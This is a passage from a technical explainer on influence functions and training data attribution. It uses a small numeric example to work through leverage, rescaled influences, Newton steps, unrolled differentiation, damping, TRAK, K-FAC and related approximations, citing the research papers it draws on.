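where sᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output on xᵢ, which is 1 for squared loss. This is the Gauss–Newton matrix. In a real network it only approximates the Hessian, because it leaves out the curvature of the outputs themselves.

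If a vector is orthogonal to every training gradient, H times that vector is zero. In the running example, with training gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), H has the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Its pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts the upper-left 2×2 block and leaves the zeros in place, giving the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying H⁺ by the test gradient (1, 2, 5) gives (−1, 3, 0), and the result would be the same with any number in place of the 5.

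Using the pseudo-inverse is correct for reweighting existing examples. When H is singular, the equation for dθ*/dwᵢ has many solutions, because we can add to any solution a vector orthogonal to the span of the training gradients and get another. Reweighted training still combines the same gradients, so its displacement stays in that span. The pseudo-inverse selects the only solution in the span.

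The inner products of (−1, 3, 0) with the two training gradients are −1 and 2. These numbers appeared earlier as the weights that the model gives to the two required changes. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, describe them as the coefficients that express the projected test gradient in terms of the training gradients, and indeed −1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 0). If αᵢ stands for the coefficient of example i, the estimate under squared loss becomes

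estimated effect of removing i = αᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The last factor is the trained model's error on the example. In the running example, the model fits both training points exactly, so both errors and both influences are zero. Zero is the correct influence for reweighting the points, because training reaches the same parameters for any positive weights.

### Removing examples

Training changes the test output by 4 if x₂ has any positive weight. If we remove x₂, training converges to (2, 0, 0) and the change is only 2. The derivative of the final output with respect to the weight is therefore zero at a weight of 1, and it doesn't reflect the jump at a weight of zero.

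| Training examples | Final displacement | Change in test output | Effect of the removal | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | | |
| x₁ only | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| x₂ only | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 4.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The jump occurs because removing an example can shrink the training span, while reweighting never does. Without x₂, the span is a line instead of a plane, and the second parameter joins the third among those that training can't move. (A run of fixed length would replace the jump with a steep slope near zero, since an example with a tiny weight takes a very long time to fit.)

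The effects of single removals also don't add up to the effect of removing the examples together. Removing x₂ lowers the test output by 2 and removing x₁ raises it by 0.5, which sums to −1.5, but removing both lowers it by 4. When only one example is removed, the remaining one partly substitutes for it.

Redundant data make this more extreme. Suppose we add the third input from earlier, with gradient (2, 1, 0) and a required change of 5. Any two of the three examples then span the plane and determine the displacement (2, 1, 0), so removing any one has no effect, and the influence estimates of zero are correct for all three. But removing both x₂ and the new input lowers the test output by 2. A search for influential pairs that starts from the effects of single removals would miss this pair.

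Exact fits are a particular problem for machine unlearning, which tries to turn a trained model into the one that retraining without certain examples would have produced. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, consider every method that updates the parameters by multiplying loss gradients by some matrix, perhaps with random noise added. They prove that if the model fits all its data exactly, the update consists only of the noise, because the loss gradients are zero on both the examples to forget and the examples to keep.

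The output gradients have not vanished, and Block and colleagues propose an alternative that uses them. It moves the parameters only in directions orthogonal to the output gradients of the remaining examples, so the model still fits those examples, and the goal is the solution with the smallest norm. To forget x₂ in the running example, we can change only the second and third parameters. If we measure the norm from the starting point, the smallest-norm solution returns the second parameter to its initial value. This changes (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0), which matches retraining. To forget x₁, we project (2, 1, 0) onto (1, 1, 0) and get (1.5, 1.5, 0), which also matches retraining. The method is exact for linear models. For other networks, the gradients change as the parameters move, so Block and colleagues alternate this step with further training on the remaining data.

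Removing an example can also make predictions vary more across training runs. Suppose the model is exactly θ·g(x) and each run starts from independent random parameters with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of the test output across runs is then the squared length of the out-of-span part, and removing x₂ raises it from 25 to 29. In a one-dimensional regression example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing a single point changed the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread across runs. Such a point would rank as unimportant by its estimated effect on the average prediction.

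### Contributions that add up to the prediction

The kernel formula divided the test change of 4 into 1 from x₁ and 3 from x₂. Removing x₁ raises the test output by 0.5 rather than lowering it by 1, because the model then has to fit x₂ alone. The coefficient of x₂ rises from 1 to 1.5, and its contribution rises from 3 to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

Tsai and colleagues derive such contributions from axioms rather than from retraining. The efficiency axiom requires the contributions of all training examples to sum to the model's output. Another requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other. They prove that five axioms, including this second one but not efficiency, force every explanation to be a weight for the training example times its similarity to the query.

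The true effects of single removals in a linearised model also have this form, with αᵢ as the similarity and the retrained model's error on the missing example as the weight. They don't satisfy efficiency, because they sum to −1.5 instead of −4. Dividing up a prediction therefore requires different numbers from working out what would happen without an example.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, satisfies the efficiency axiom and still uses real retraining. It averages the change an example causes when it is added, over all possible orders of adding the examples. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds another 2. If x₂ comes first, it adds 4.5 and x₁ then subtracts 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for x₁ and 3.25 for x₂, which sum to 4. However, the exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, and 0.75 is not the effect of removing x₁ from the full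 set.

### Leverage

If training penalises the displacement, the output no longer jumps when a weight reaches zero, so we can measure how much of the true effect the derivative captures. With a penalty of strength β = 1, the running example has kernel coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, the test output changes by 3, and the errors on the two training points are −0.6 and −0.8. The penalty adds β to the diagonal of H, which makes H invertible. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ become 0 and 1, so the influence estimates are 0 for removing x₁ and −0.8 for removing x₂. Retraining without each point gives true effects of 0 and −2, respectively.

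The missing quantity is the leverage of an example,

hᵢ = g(xᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(xᵢ)

Under squared loss, the leverage of xᵢ is how much the model's output on xᵢ rises when we raise the target of xᵢ by 1. It is close to 0 if other examples determine that output and close to 1 if xᵢ alone determines it. In the running example, the leverages are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂.

A short argument leads from leverage to the exact effect. Let f₋ᵢ be the model trained without example i. Suppose we keep the example but replace its target with f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), the value that f₋ᵢ already predicts. Then f₋ᵢ has no error on it and still minimises the loss, so training on all the data with this new target gives f₋ᵢ. Removing an example therefore has the same effect as changing its target by f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ. By the definition of leverage, this changes the output on xᵢ by hᵢ times as much:

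f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ) = hᵢ (f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Rearranging gives the error of the retrained model on the missing example, f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ). The test output moves by αᵢ for each unit of change in the target, so

true effect of removing i = αᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

For x₂ this is 1 × (−0.8)/0.4 = −2, which matches the result of retraining. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) credits the corresponding formula for the weights of a linear regression to a 1974 paper by Miller.

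The influence function thus predicts only a fraction 1 − hᵢ of the effect. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the mean of its n targets, every leverage is 1/n, which explains the fraction (n − 1)/n found there.

Without a penalty, the leverages of all examples sum to the dimension of the span of the training gradients. If 1,000 examples span 10 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.01, and the influence function misses about 1 per cent of the effect of removing a typical example. If they span 1,000 dimensions, every leverage is 1, and the influence function misses the whole effect. A leverage of 1 means that the example's gradient is not a linear combination of the others, so removing the example shrinks the span.

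Zhang and Zhang describe the same error as a mix-up between two residuals. The estimate uses the model's error on an example it has trained on, while the truth depends on the error it would make without that example. They prove that the relative error for the effect on a test loss is at least about

λ_min / (λ_min + β)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. (The exact bound subtracts a term that is usually small.) With β = 1, this is 28 per cent in the running example, and it approaches 100 per cent as the penalty weakens. This gives a theoretical reason for the earlier observation that influence estimates are poor in networks trained with little regularisation. They also find larger errors for training images in sparsely populated regions of the data, which have few similar images to take their place.

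As β goes to zero, the error on the training example and 1 − hᵢ both go to zero, and the formula turns into 0/0. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives a shortcut for this limit, which shows that the retrained model's error on the missing example is

f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ = −cᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where cᵢ is the example's kernel coefficient and (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is a diagonal entry of the inverse kernel matrix. In the running example without a penalty, both coefficients are 1 and the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, so the errors are −0.5 and −1. Multiplying them by α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 2 gives effects of 0.5 and −2, in agreement with the table. The kernel matrix therefore contains the exact effects of removal even when every influence is zero.

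These errors also measure how well the model predicts examples it hasn't seen. In *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) calculated them for an infinitely wide network with five layers. The average leave-one-out error closely followed the error on separate test images for training sets of about 500 to 20,000 images. They also took a ResNet-18 trained on one set of photographs and refitted its last layer to another. The formula predicted 67.5 per cent accuracy from the training data alone, and the accuracy on test images was 67.2 per cent.

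### Rescaled influence functions

Dividing each influence by 1 − hᵢ takes little extra computation, because the leverage hᵢ uses the same inverse matrix as the influence. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes this as a general replacement for ordinary influence functions. It estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the rescaled influences of its members. One can therefore find the group of a given size with the largest estimated effect by taking the examples with the largest individual estimates.

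Adding the effects ignores interactions between examples. The exact formula for a group replaces the division by 1 − hᵢ with the inverse of a small matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1 − hᵢ, and its off-diagonal entries are −g(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹g(xⱼ), which measure how much two examples overlap. In the running example with β = 1, the overlap is 0.2. Removing both examples causes a drop of 3, but ordinary influences predict 0.8 and rescaled influences predict 2.

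Rubinstein and Hopkins compared ordinary and rescaled influence functions with actual retraining on five classification tasks, covering photographs, emails and sound recordings. They trained logistic regressions, mostly on features from a pretrained network, and removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data, choosing some groups at random and others for their similarity. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing the data. Rescaled ones came much closer, though less so on the sound recordings.

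One of the tasks, telling dogs from fish, had 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images. Ordinary influences were accurate on this task only under strong regularisation, which lowers the leverage of every training image, while the rescaled version was also accurate under weak regularisation.

These results help explain why ordinary influence estimates are often too small but still rank groups of examples in roughly the right order, a pattern that had puzzled earlier researchers. This is expected if most examples have similar leverage, because dividing every estimate by the same number changes their size but not their order. The order can be wrong when leverages differ. On a task of telling cats from dogs, the relationship between estimated and true effects depended on how the groups were chosen, and ordinary influence estimates ranked some groups wrongly.

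Differences in leverage also matter for finding corrupted data. Rubinstein and Hopkins inserted a mislabelled copy of a test image into the training set and estimated how much removing it would change the prediction for that image. An unusual image with a wrong label can have high leverage, because other examples have little effect on how the model fits it. Its error after training is then small, and so is its ordinary influence, even though removing it would change the prediction a lot. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the true changes. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the method to be a secure defence against deliberate poisoning in general.

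Their theory covers models in which no leverage is too close to 1 and different examples overlap little. For linear regression with n random training inputs and d features, where n exceeds d by a constant factor, they argue that the rescaled estimate is good when far fewer than n/√d examples are removed. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 features, n/√d is 200. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covered at most about n/d² removals, which is less than one here. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and they describe how many removals the proofs cover, not how large the two methods' errors actually are.

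### Newton steps

The error from interactions disappears if we recalculate the curvature for each group. A Newton step starts from the trained parameters and jumps to the minimum of the quadratic function that best matches the remaining loss nearby. For removing a group T, it changes the parameters by

H₋ₜ⁻¹ Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*), summing over the examples in T

where H₋ₜ is the Hessian without those examples. The influence function differs only in using the full Hessian. Under squared loss, the remaining loss of a linearised model is exactly quadratic, so one step reaches its minimum. In the running example with β = 1, the step for removing both examples changes the displacement by (−1.4, −0.8, 0), which returns it to zero and gives the correct drop of 3. A rescaled influence is the Newton step for removing a single example.

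The step requires a new matrix inverse for each group, and the effects are no longer additive. With other losses, the step is also inexact because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how large the errors are for logistic regression with random, normally distributed features. When k examples out of n are removed at random from a model with d features, the average error of the Newton step in the parameters grows as

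kd / n²

and the average gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate grows as

(k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5) / n²

These rates are provably correct up to logarithmic factors, provided k and d are both much smaller than √n. For a single removal with 100 features, the second expression is about ten times the first, so nearly all of the influence function's error comes from using the old curvature. For worst-case groups, the Newton step is still more accurate than the influence function when the group is small compared with the number of features, but may not be when the group is much larger.

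Earlier guarantees assumed that the loss curves upwards strongly everywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins assume this only near the end of the Newton step, which is more realistic. But a model that fits its data exactly, with no penalty, doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because its loss is flat in every direction outside the span. Its loss gradients are also zero, so a Newton step with the pseudo-inverse predicts no change, just as the influence function does, however accurate the curvature matrix is.

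### Adding examples

Suppose we train without a penalty and add to the running example a training example with gradient (0, 0, 1) and a required change of 1. Training now moves the third parameter to 1, so the displacement becomes (2, 1, 1) and the change in the test output rises from 4 to 9. The influence of adding an example is −g(x)ᵀH⁺∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the new example's loss gradient at the current parameters. Here ∇ℓ is (0, 0, −1), which the pseudo-inverse H⁺ maps to zero, so the formula predicts no change.

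The true derivative doesn't exist here, because training eventually fits the new example if it has any positive weight, however small, and the test change is then 9. The pseudo-inverse was right for existing examples because reweighting them can't move the parameters out of the span. Adding the new example can, so discarding its gradient isn't justified. Practical methods often add damping to H, which restores the discarded directions but makes the size of the predicted change depend on the amount of damping.

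A new example inside the span causes the opposite error. Suppose its gradient is (1, 2, 0), the in-span part of the test gradient, and its required change is 5. The current model gives 4, so its error is −1, and the influence formula predicts the test change will rise by 5, from 4 to 9. Retraining raises it only to 4.83. The derivative treats the model's error on the new example as fixed at −1, but the error shrinks as the example's weight grows and the model starts to fit it.

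The correction is similar to the one for removals. If q = g(x_new)ᵀH⁺g(x_new), the true effect of adding an in-span example is the influence estimate divided by 1 + q. In this case q = 5, so the true effect is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The influence function therefore underestimates the effect of removing an example and overestimates the effect of adding an in-span one. For an example outside the span, it can miss the effect completely.

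### Differentiating through training

Instead of assuming that training reaches a minimum, we can follow the effect of an example's weight through every step. This is called unrolled differentiation. Let the response rₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to the weight of example i. For full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the chain rule gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) rₜ − η∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

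The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the direct effect of the current step. In a real network, H and the loss gradient change at every step.

The response can differ from the effect of removal. For example, if x₁ is the only training example and the required change is 2, the test output rises by 2(1 − exp(−ηwt)) after time t, where w is the weight of x₁. The derivative with respect to w at w = 1 is 2ηt exp(−ηt), which is 0.74 at ηt = 1 and less than 0.001 at ηt = 10. Removing x₁ lowers the test output by 1.26 at ηt = 1 and by 2.00 at ηt = 10. The derivative therefore approaches zero as training approaches an exact fit, even though the effect of removing x₁ grows.

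Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove what happens to the response when stochastic gradient descent runs for a long time in a general network. With probability 1, the response approaches

−H⁺∇ℓᵢ(θ*) + v

where θ* is a local minimum and v is some vector in the null space of H, which means that Hv = 0. The first term is the influence function with a pseudo-inverse. The theorem doesn't determine v, which depends on the path that training took and may never settle on a fixed value.

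For a query, v adds g(x)·v to the derivative of the output. Only the part of the query's gradient in the null space contributes, and in a linearised model with squared loss this is the out-of-span part. If v were (0, 0, 0.1) in the running example, it would add 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but v is zero there because the response starts at zero and every loss gradient lies in the span. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that this holds throughout training for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

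A real network can have a nonzero v because its gradients change during training. An example might change the third parameter early in training, when its gradient still has a third entry, and stop doing so later. If no example affects that parameter at the end, the early change remains in the final model. The influence function can't recover this change because it uses only the gradients and curvature at the end of training.

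The theorem doesn't require a convex loss or a single minimum, but it has several other conditions:

- The Hessian of the training loss and the example's loss gradient must be bounded and must not change too abruptly.
- The learning rate must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps could still cover any distance.
- The parameters and the response must stay bounded, and training must end at a local minimum and not at a saddle point.
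- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian must stay above some fixed positive number at all the minima.
- Near the minima, training must settle quickly enough for the total effect of its remaining movement to be finite.
- The loss gradient of the reweighted example must have no component in the null space of the Hessian at any of the minima.

To check the result, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks to predict the strength of concrete. The correlation between the predictions from unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90 per cent late in training. The queries' gradients had only a tiny component in the null space, so v could hardly affect the predictions. This was one small regression task, and the component could be larger in a network with far more parameters than training gradients.

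The last condition on the list fails for new data. The added example with gradient (0, 0, 1) has a loss gradient entirely in the null space. If we start from the fitted model and give this example an infinitesimal weight, each step adds η to the third entry of the response, and H never reduces it. For a full unit of weight, the predicted change in the test output is 5ηt. This prediction passes the true value of 5 at ηt = 1 and then grows without limit, while the pseudo-inverse formula gives zero at every time.

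## How do practical methods treat directions outside the span?

The exact influence formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this matrix would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Practical methods therefore damp the matrix, compress the gradients, build the matrix from smaller ones or leave it out. For existing training examples, the exact formula gives no weight to the part of a test gradient that lies outside the span, but some practical methods do give it weight.

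### Damping

Damping adds a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of H, so that H has an inverse. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, work out the effect along each eigenvector of H. Without damping, every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue contributes about equally to a typical influence, because the inverse cancels the differences in gradient size. Damping multiplies the contribution of an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ by

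σ / (σ + λ)

This is the same fraction as for a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the starting weights. If training used such a penalty, the Hessian should include its strength, so adding it is exact. Otherwise, damping makes the formula describe a different training run.

The table gives the weights αᵢ that multiply the model's errors on x₁ and x₂. It also gives the estimated effect on the test output of adding the example with gradient (0, 0, 1) and a required change of 1. The true effect is 5.

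| Damping λ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Estimated effect of the new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (pseudo-inverse) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.96 | 1.97 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.05 |

The out-of-span part of the test gradient, the 5, doesn't affect the two weights at any level of damping, because the damped inverse multiplies it by 1/λ and leaves it orthogonal to every training gradient. But damping can change the sign of an influence, as it does for x₁ when λ passes 1. As λ grows, the two weights approach 1/λ and 3/λ, so they become proportional to the plain inner products of the test gradient with the training gradients.

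The estimate for the new example is 5/λ, so it depends on the choice of damping, and it matches the true effect at λ = 1 only by coincidence. If the new gradient were (0, 0, 2), the true effect would be 2.5 and the estimate at λ = 1 would be 10.

Dividing by 1 + q, the previous section's correction for added examples, removes most of the problem. Here q is 1/λ, so the corrected estimate is 5/(1 + λ), which is 4.95 for λ = 0.01 and approaches the true value as λ shrinks.

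### Random projection and TRAK

A random projection compresses each gradient from p numbers to a much smaller number k. The best-known method of this kind is TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe in five steps:

1. Linearise the trained network around its final parameters. For a classifier, this turns training into a logistic regression whose inputs are the output gradients.
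2. Multiply every gradient by the same random p × k matrix, which gives a compressed gradient φ.
3. Estimate the influence of training example i as φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ). The rows of Φ are the compressed training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example i.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Average the gradient part and the factor 1 − pᵢ separately, then multiply the two averages.
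5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set a score to zero if it would change sign. This step assumes that each prediction depends on only a few training examples.

The full formula for logistic regression also divides by one minus the leverage and weights the examples by the curvature of their losses. Park and colleagues left out both steps because they made little difference in experiments. The small effect of the leverage is unsurprising when k is much smaller than the number of examples n, because the compressed gradients span at most k dimensions and so their average leverage is at most k/n.

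The out-of-span part can change the weights of the training examples. For example, suppose k = 2 and the random matrix has the columns (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). The training gradients become (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the test gradient becomes (8, 4). Since (8, 4) = 4 × (1, 1) + 2 × (2, 0), the weights are 4 and 2, when they should be −1 and 2.

All of the error comes from the out-of-span part. The in-span part, (1, 2, 0), projects to (3, −1), which gives the correct weights, −1 and 2. The out-of-span part, (0, 0, 5), projects to (5, 5). This is five times the compressed gradient of x₁, so it adds 5 to the weight of x₁. The out-of-span part was at right angles to the gradient of x₁ before the projection, but random projections preserve angles only approximately.

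*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this error leakage. It proves an upper bound on the leakage that is proportional to the length of the out-of-span part, shrinks as 1/√k for a large enough projection, and grows quickly as the damping weakens. If the 5 in the test gradient were 500, the exact influences of x₁ and x₂ would stay the same but the leakage would be 100 times larger.

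Averaging over independent projections helps because leakage is as likely to be positive as negative. If the last entry of both columns were −1 instead of 1, the weights would be −6 and 2. Averaging the weights from the two projections gives the correct values, −1 and 2.

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that the projection roughly preserves distances within a fixed set of vectors. Hu and colleagues object that influence depends on the inverse of a matrix, and preserving distances doesn't ensure that the projection preserves this inverse. They prove that, without damping, a projection preserves all influences between in-span gradients if and only if it keeps every direction of the training span distinct, which requires k to be at least the dimension of the span. For smaller k, even approximate accuracy isn't guaranteed. For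 example, projecting with the single column (1, −1, 1) maps the gradient of x₂ to zero, so its estimated influence on every query is zero.

With damping, the necessary k depends instead on the effective dimension, which is the sum of σ/(σ + λ) over the eigenvalues. In the running example with λ = 1, the effective dimension is 0.72 + 0.28 = 1, while the span has two dimensions. The difference can be far greater in large models, since most of their eigenvalues are tiny. This lower requirement covers only the in-span part, and the guarantee against leakage still requires k on the order of the span's full dimension.

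Hu and colleagues measured the errors for three image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 examples. The errors began to fall once k was about as large as the effective dimension, and leakage also decreased quickly as k grew. They recommend first choosing the damping that best predicts the results of retraining on a small validation set, then raising k to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension. Stronger damping brings the compressed estimates closer to the uncompressed ones, but only because both become less sensitive to curvature. Intermediate damping usually gave the best predictions.

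### Which of TRAK's approximations matter most

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, compare the error from each step of TRAK with the true effect of removing one training example. Whether the query is identical to that example or independent of it, the error from linearising the network can be as large as the true effect. The error from using a leave-one-out formula instead of retraining the linearised model is smaller by a factor of about √n, so it hardly matters in a large data set.

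Projection shrinks all the scores, but it shrinks the important ones more. The score for an identical query falls in proportion to k/p, because a random projection keeps about that share of a gradient's squared length. The score for an independent query falls only in proportion to √(k/p), because the inner product of two unrelated gradients is already small and random before projection. If k is 1 per cent of p, scores fall to about 1 per cent of their original size for identical queries and about 10 per cent for independent ones.

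Tong and colleagues tested this on a three-class classifier with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of scores for identical queries by the 95th percentile of scores for independent ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups of scores barely overlap.

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effect of removal | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| With projection, k = 75% of p | 1.42 |
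| k = 50% of p | 1.11 |
| k = 25% of p | 0.89 |
| k = 10% of p | 0.42 |

TRAK's scores can therefore separate strong influences from weak ones if k is large enough, even though the scores have the wrong size and may rank individual examples wrongly. In the theory, k must be much larger than p/‖θ*‖², where θ* is the true parameter vector. Averaging the scores of M models with independent projections lowers this requirement by a factor of M. TRAK's own averaging in step 4 leaves a bias in the size of the scores that adding models doesn't remove, but the scores can still separate strong influences from weak ones.

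The main theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples and that the training gradients vary in every direction, so there is no out-of-span part and no leakage. For models with more parameters than examples, Tong and colleagues only sketch an extension with a ridge penalty, in which a small k weakens the separation in the same way.

### Curvature matrices built from smaller ones

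Another way to save memory is to give the curvature matrix a simple structure. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for each weight is the input that the weight receives times the derivative with respect to the output that it feeds. If a lists the layer's inputs and b lists the derivatives with respect to its outputs, the gradient is the Kronecker product a ⊗ b, which contains every product of an entry of a and an entry of b.

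Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, uses this structure. The exact Gauss–Newton matrix for a layer averages (aaᵀ) ⊗ (bbᵀ) over the training examples. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and bbᵀ separately and takes the Kronecker product of the two averages, which needs much less memory to store and much less computation to invert. It also treats different layers as unrelated. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the approximation within a layer is exact for a single training example, and for deep linear networks under squared loss.

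With more examples, K-FAC can give weight to directions outside the training span. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. In the first training example, a and b are both (1, 0), and in the second, both are (1, 1). The gradients with respect to the four weights are

(1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1)

The two examples' gradients span two dimensions, so the exact matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues. K-FAC gives the matrix that would result from pairing every a with every b, including the a of one example with the b of the other. The pairs that mix examples add new directions, so all four eigenvalues become nonzero. In general, the rank of a Kronecker product (its number of independent directions) is the product of the ranks of its two factors. A hundred examples could therefore give K-FAC up to 10,000 directions in a large layer, where the real gradients span at most 100.

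A query with a = (0, 1) and b = (1, −1) has gradient (0, 0, 1, −1), which is orthogonal to both training gradients, so the exact influences are zero. But K-FAC under squared loss without damping gives the two training examples weights of −4 and −2.

A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but recalculates the eigenvalues from the real gradients. This makes the eigenvalues add up to the correct total, but it doesn't restore the missing zeros:

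| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Weights of the two training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.30, 0.70, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| K-FAC | 3.43, 0.50, 0.50, 0.07 | −4, −2 |
| EK-FAC | 4.11, 0.40, 0.40, 0.09 | −3.2, −1.8 |

The extra directions to which K-FAC assigns curvature aren't necessarily harmful for predictions about new data. K-FAC in effect assumes that future examples will recombine the inputs and derivatives of past ones, which may be more accurate than assuming that all directions outside the span are equally flat. It also leaves fewer directions where the curvature comes only from damping.

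How the methods treat directions outside the span may partly explain a difference that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. TRAK often failed completely when the damping was too small, while influence functions with EK-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value. This matters in practice because tuning the damping requires retraining the model many times. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of directions outside the span, since the two methods also used different versions of the curvature matrix.

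Kronecker products also reduce the memory needed for projection. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, compresses a and b separately and multiplies the results. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a projection to about 4,000 dimensions, they estimate that this shrinks the projection matrices from 128 terabytes to 1 gigabyte. However, the theory of Hu and colleagues suggests that LoGra needs a larger k for the same accuracy. Halving the error would take about 16 times as many dimensions, compared with four times for an ordinary random projection.

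LoGra can also project onto the strongest K-FAC eigenvectors instead of random directions. This removes weak directions completely, whereas damping suppresses them gradually. If the chosen directions were exact eigenvectors inside the training span, the projection would discard the whole out-of-span part and there would be no leakage. K-FAC's eigenvectors are only approximate, so some leakage can remain.

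### Solving for the inverse in steps

Influence functions don't need the whole inverse matrix, only its product with the query's gradient. We can approach that product in small steps, each of which multiplies a vector by H without ever storing H. With step size s, a component of the gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ ends up multiplied by

(1 − (1 − sσ)ᴶ) / σ

after J steps. As J grows, this approaches the exact value of 1/σ, but it takes longest in the weak directions. In the running example, with s = 0.3, ten steps complete practically all of the strong direction and 70 per cent of the weak one.

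*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J steps of size s has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(sJ) to the damping λ. A user who sets a small λ but stops early may therefore apply much stronger damping than intended. The user can't compensate by taking larger steps, because the process diverges if s is too large for the strongest direction. Reaching an accurate answer can take thousands of steps.

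Wang and colleagues propose ASTRA, which multiplies each step by the inverse of the damped EK-FAC matrix to make progress more even across strong and weak directions. The first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC estimate, and later steps correct it using the real gradients. In the two-input example above, the weights of −3.2 and −1.8 would shrink towards the correct value of zero. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

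The biggest improvement was on a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions. Averaged over several models, the rank correlation between predictions and the results of actual retraining rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the weak directions matter. On images of digits and of clothing, they restricted the calculation to directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001. Predictions improved substantially as they included weaker directions. This is evidence against strong damping and against projections that keep only the strongest directions. It doesn't contradict the theorems of Hu and colleagues, who showed that a projection can neglect weak directions and still reproduce the damped influence, because the damped influence may itself predict retraining poorly.

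### Finite training time

The choice of damping can instead come from the length of training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, start from the step-by-step derivative in the previous section and assume that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant over a stretch of K steps. The method, called SOURCE, then multiplies the component of a gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ by

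(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

This expression is close to the usual 1/σ for a strong direction. As σ approaches zero, 1/σ grows without limit, but the expression approaches ηK because an example's pushes in a flat direction add up over the K steps.

Bae and colleagues point out that damping with λ = 1/(ηK) behaves similarly. For a learning rate of η = 0.1 and K = 100 steps, λ is 0.1. The table compares the multipliers in the running example.

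| Method | Strong direction (σ = 2.618) | Weak direction (σ = 0.382) | Outside the span (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.38 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Damping, λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 |
| SOURCE, ηK = 1 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1 |

For the new example, SOURCE gives the same estimate as unrolled differentiation, 5ηK. If the example had been present from the start, the true effect after K steps would be 5(1 − exp(−ηK)). At ηK = 0.1, the estimate is 0.50 and the true effect is 0.48, but at ηK = 10 they are 50 and 5. Using training time is better justified than using an arbitrary λ, but the estimate is still much too large once training is long enough to fit the new example.

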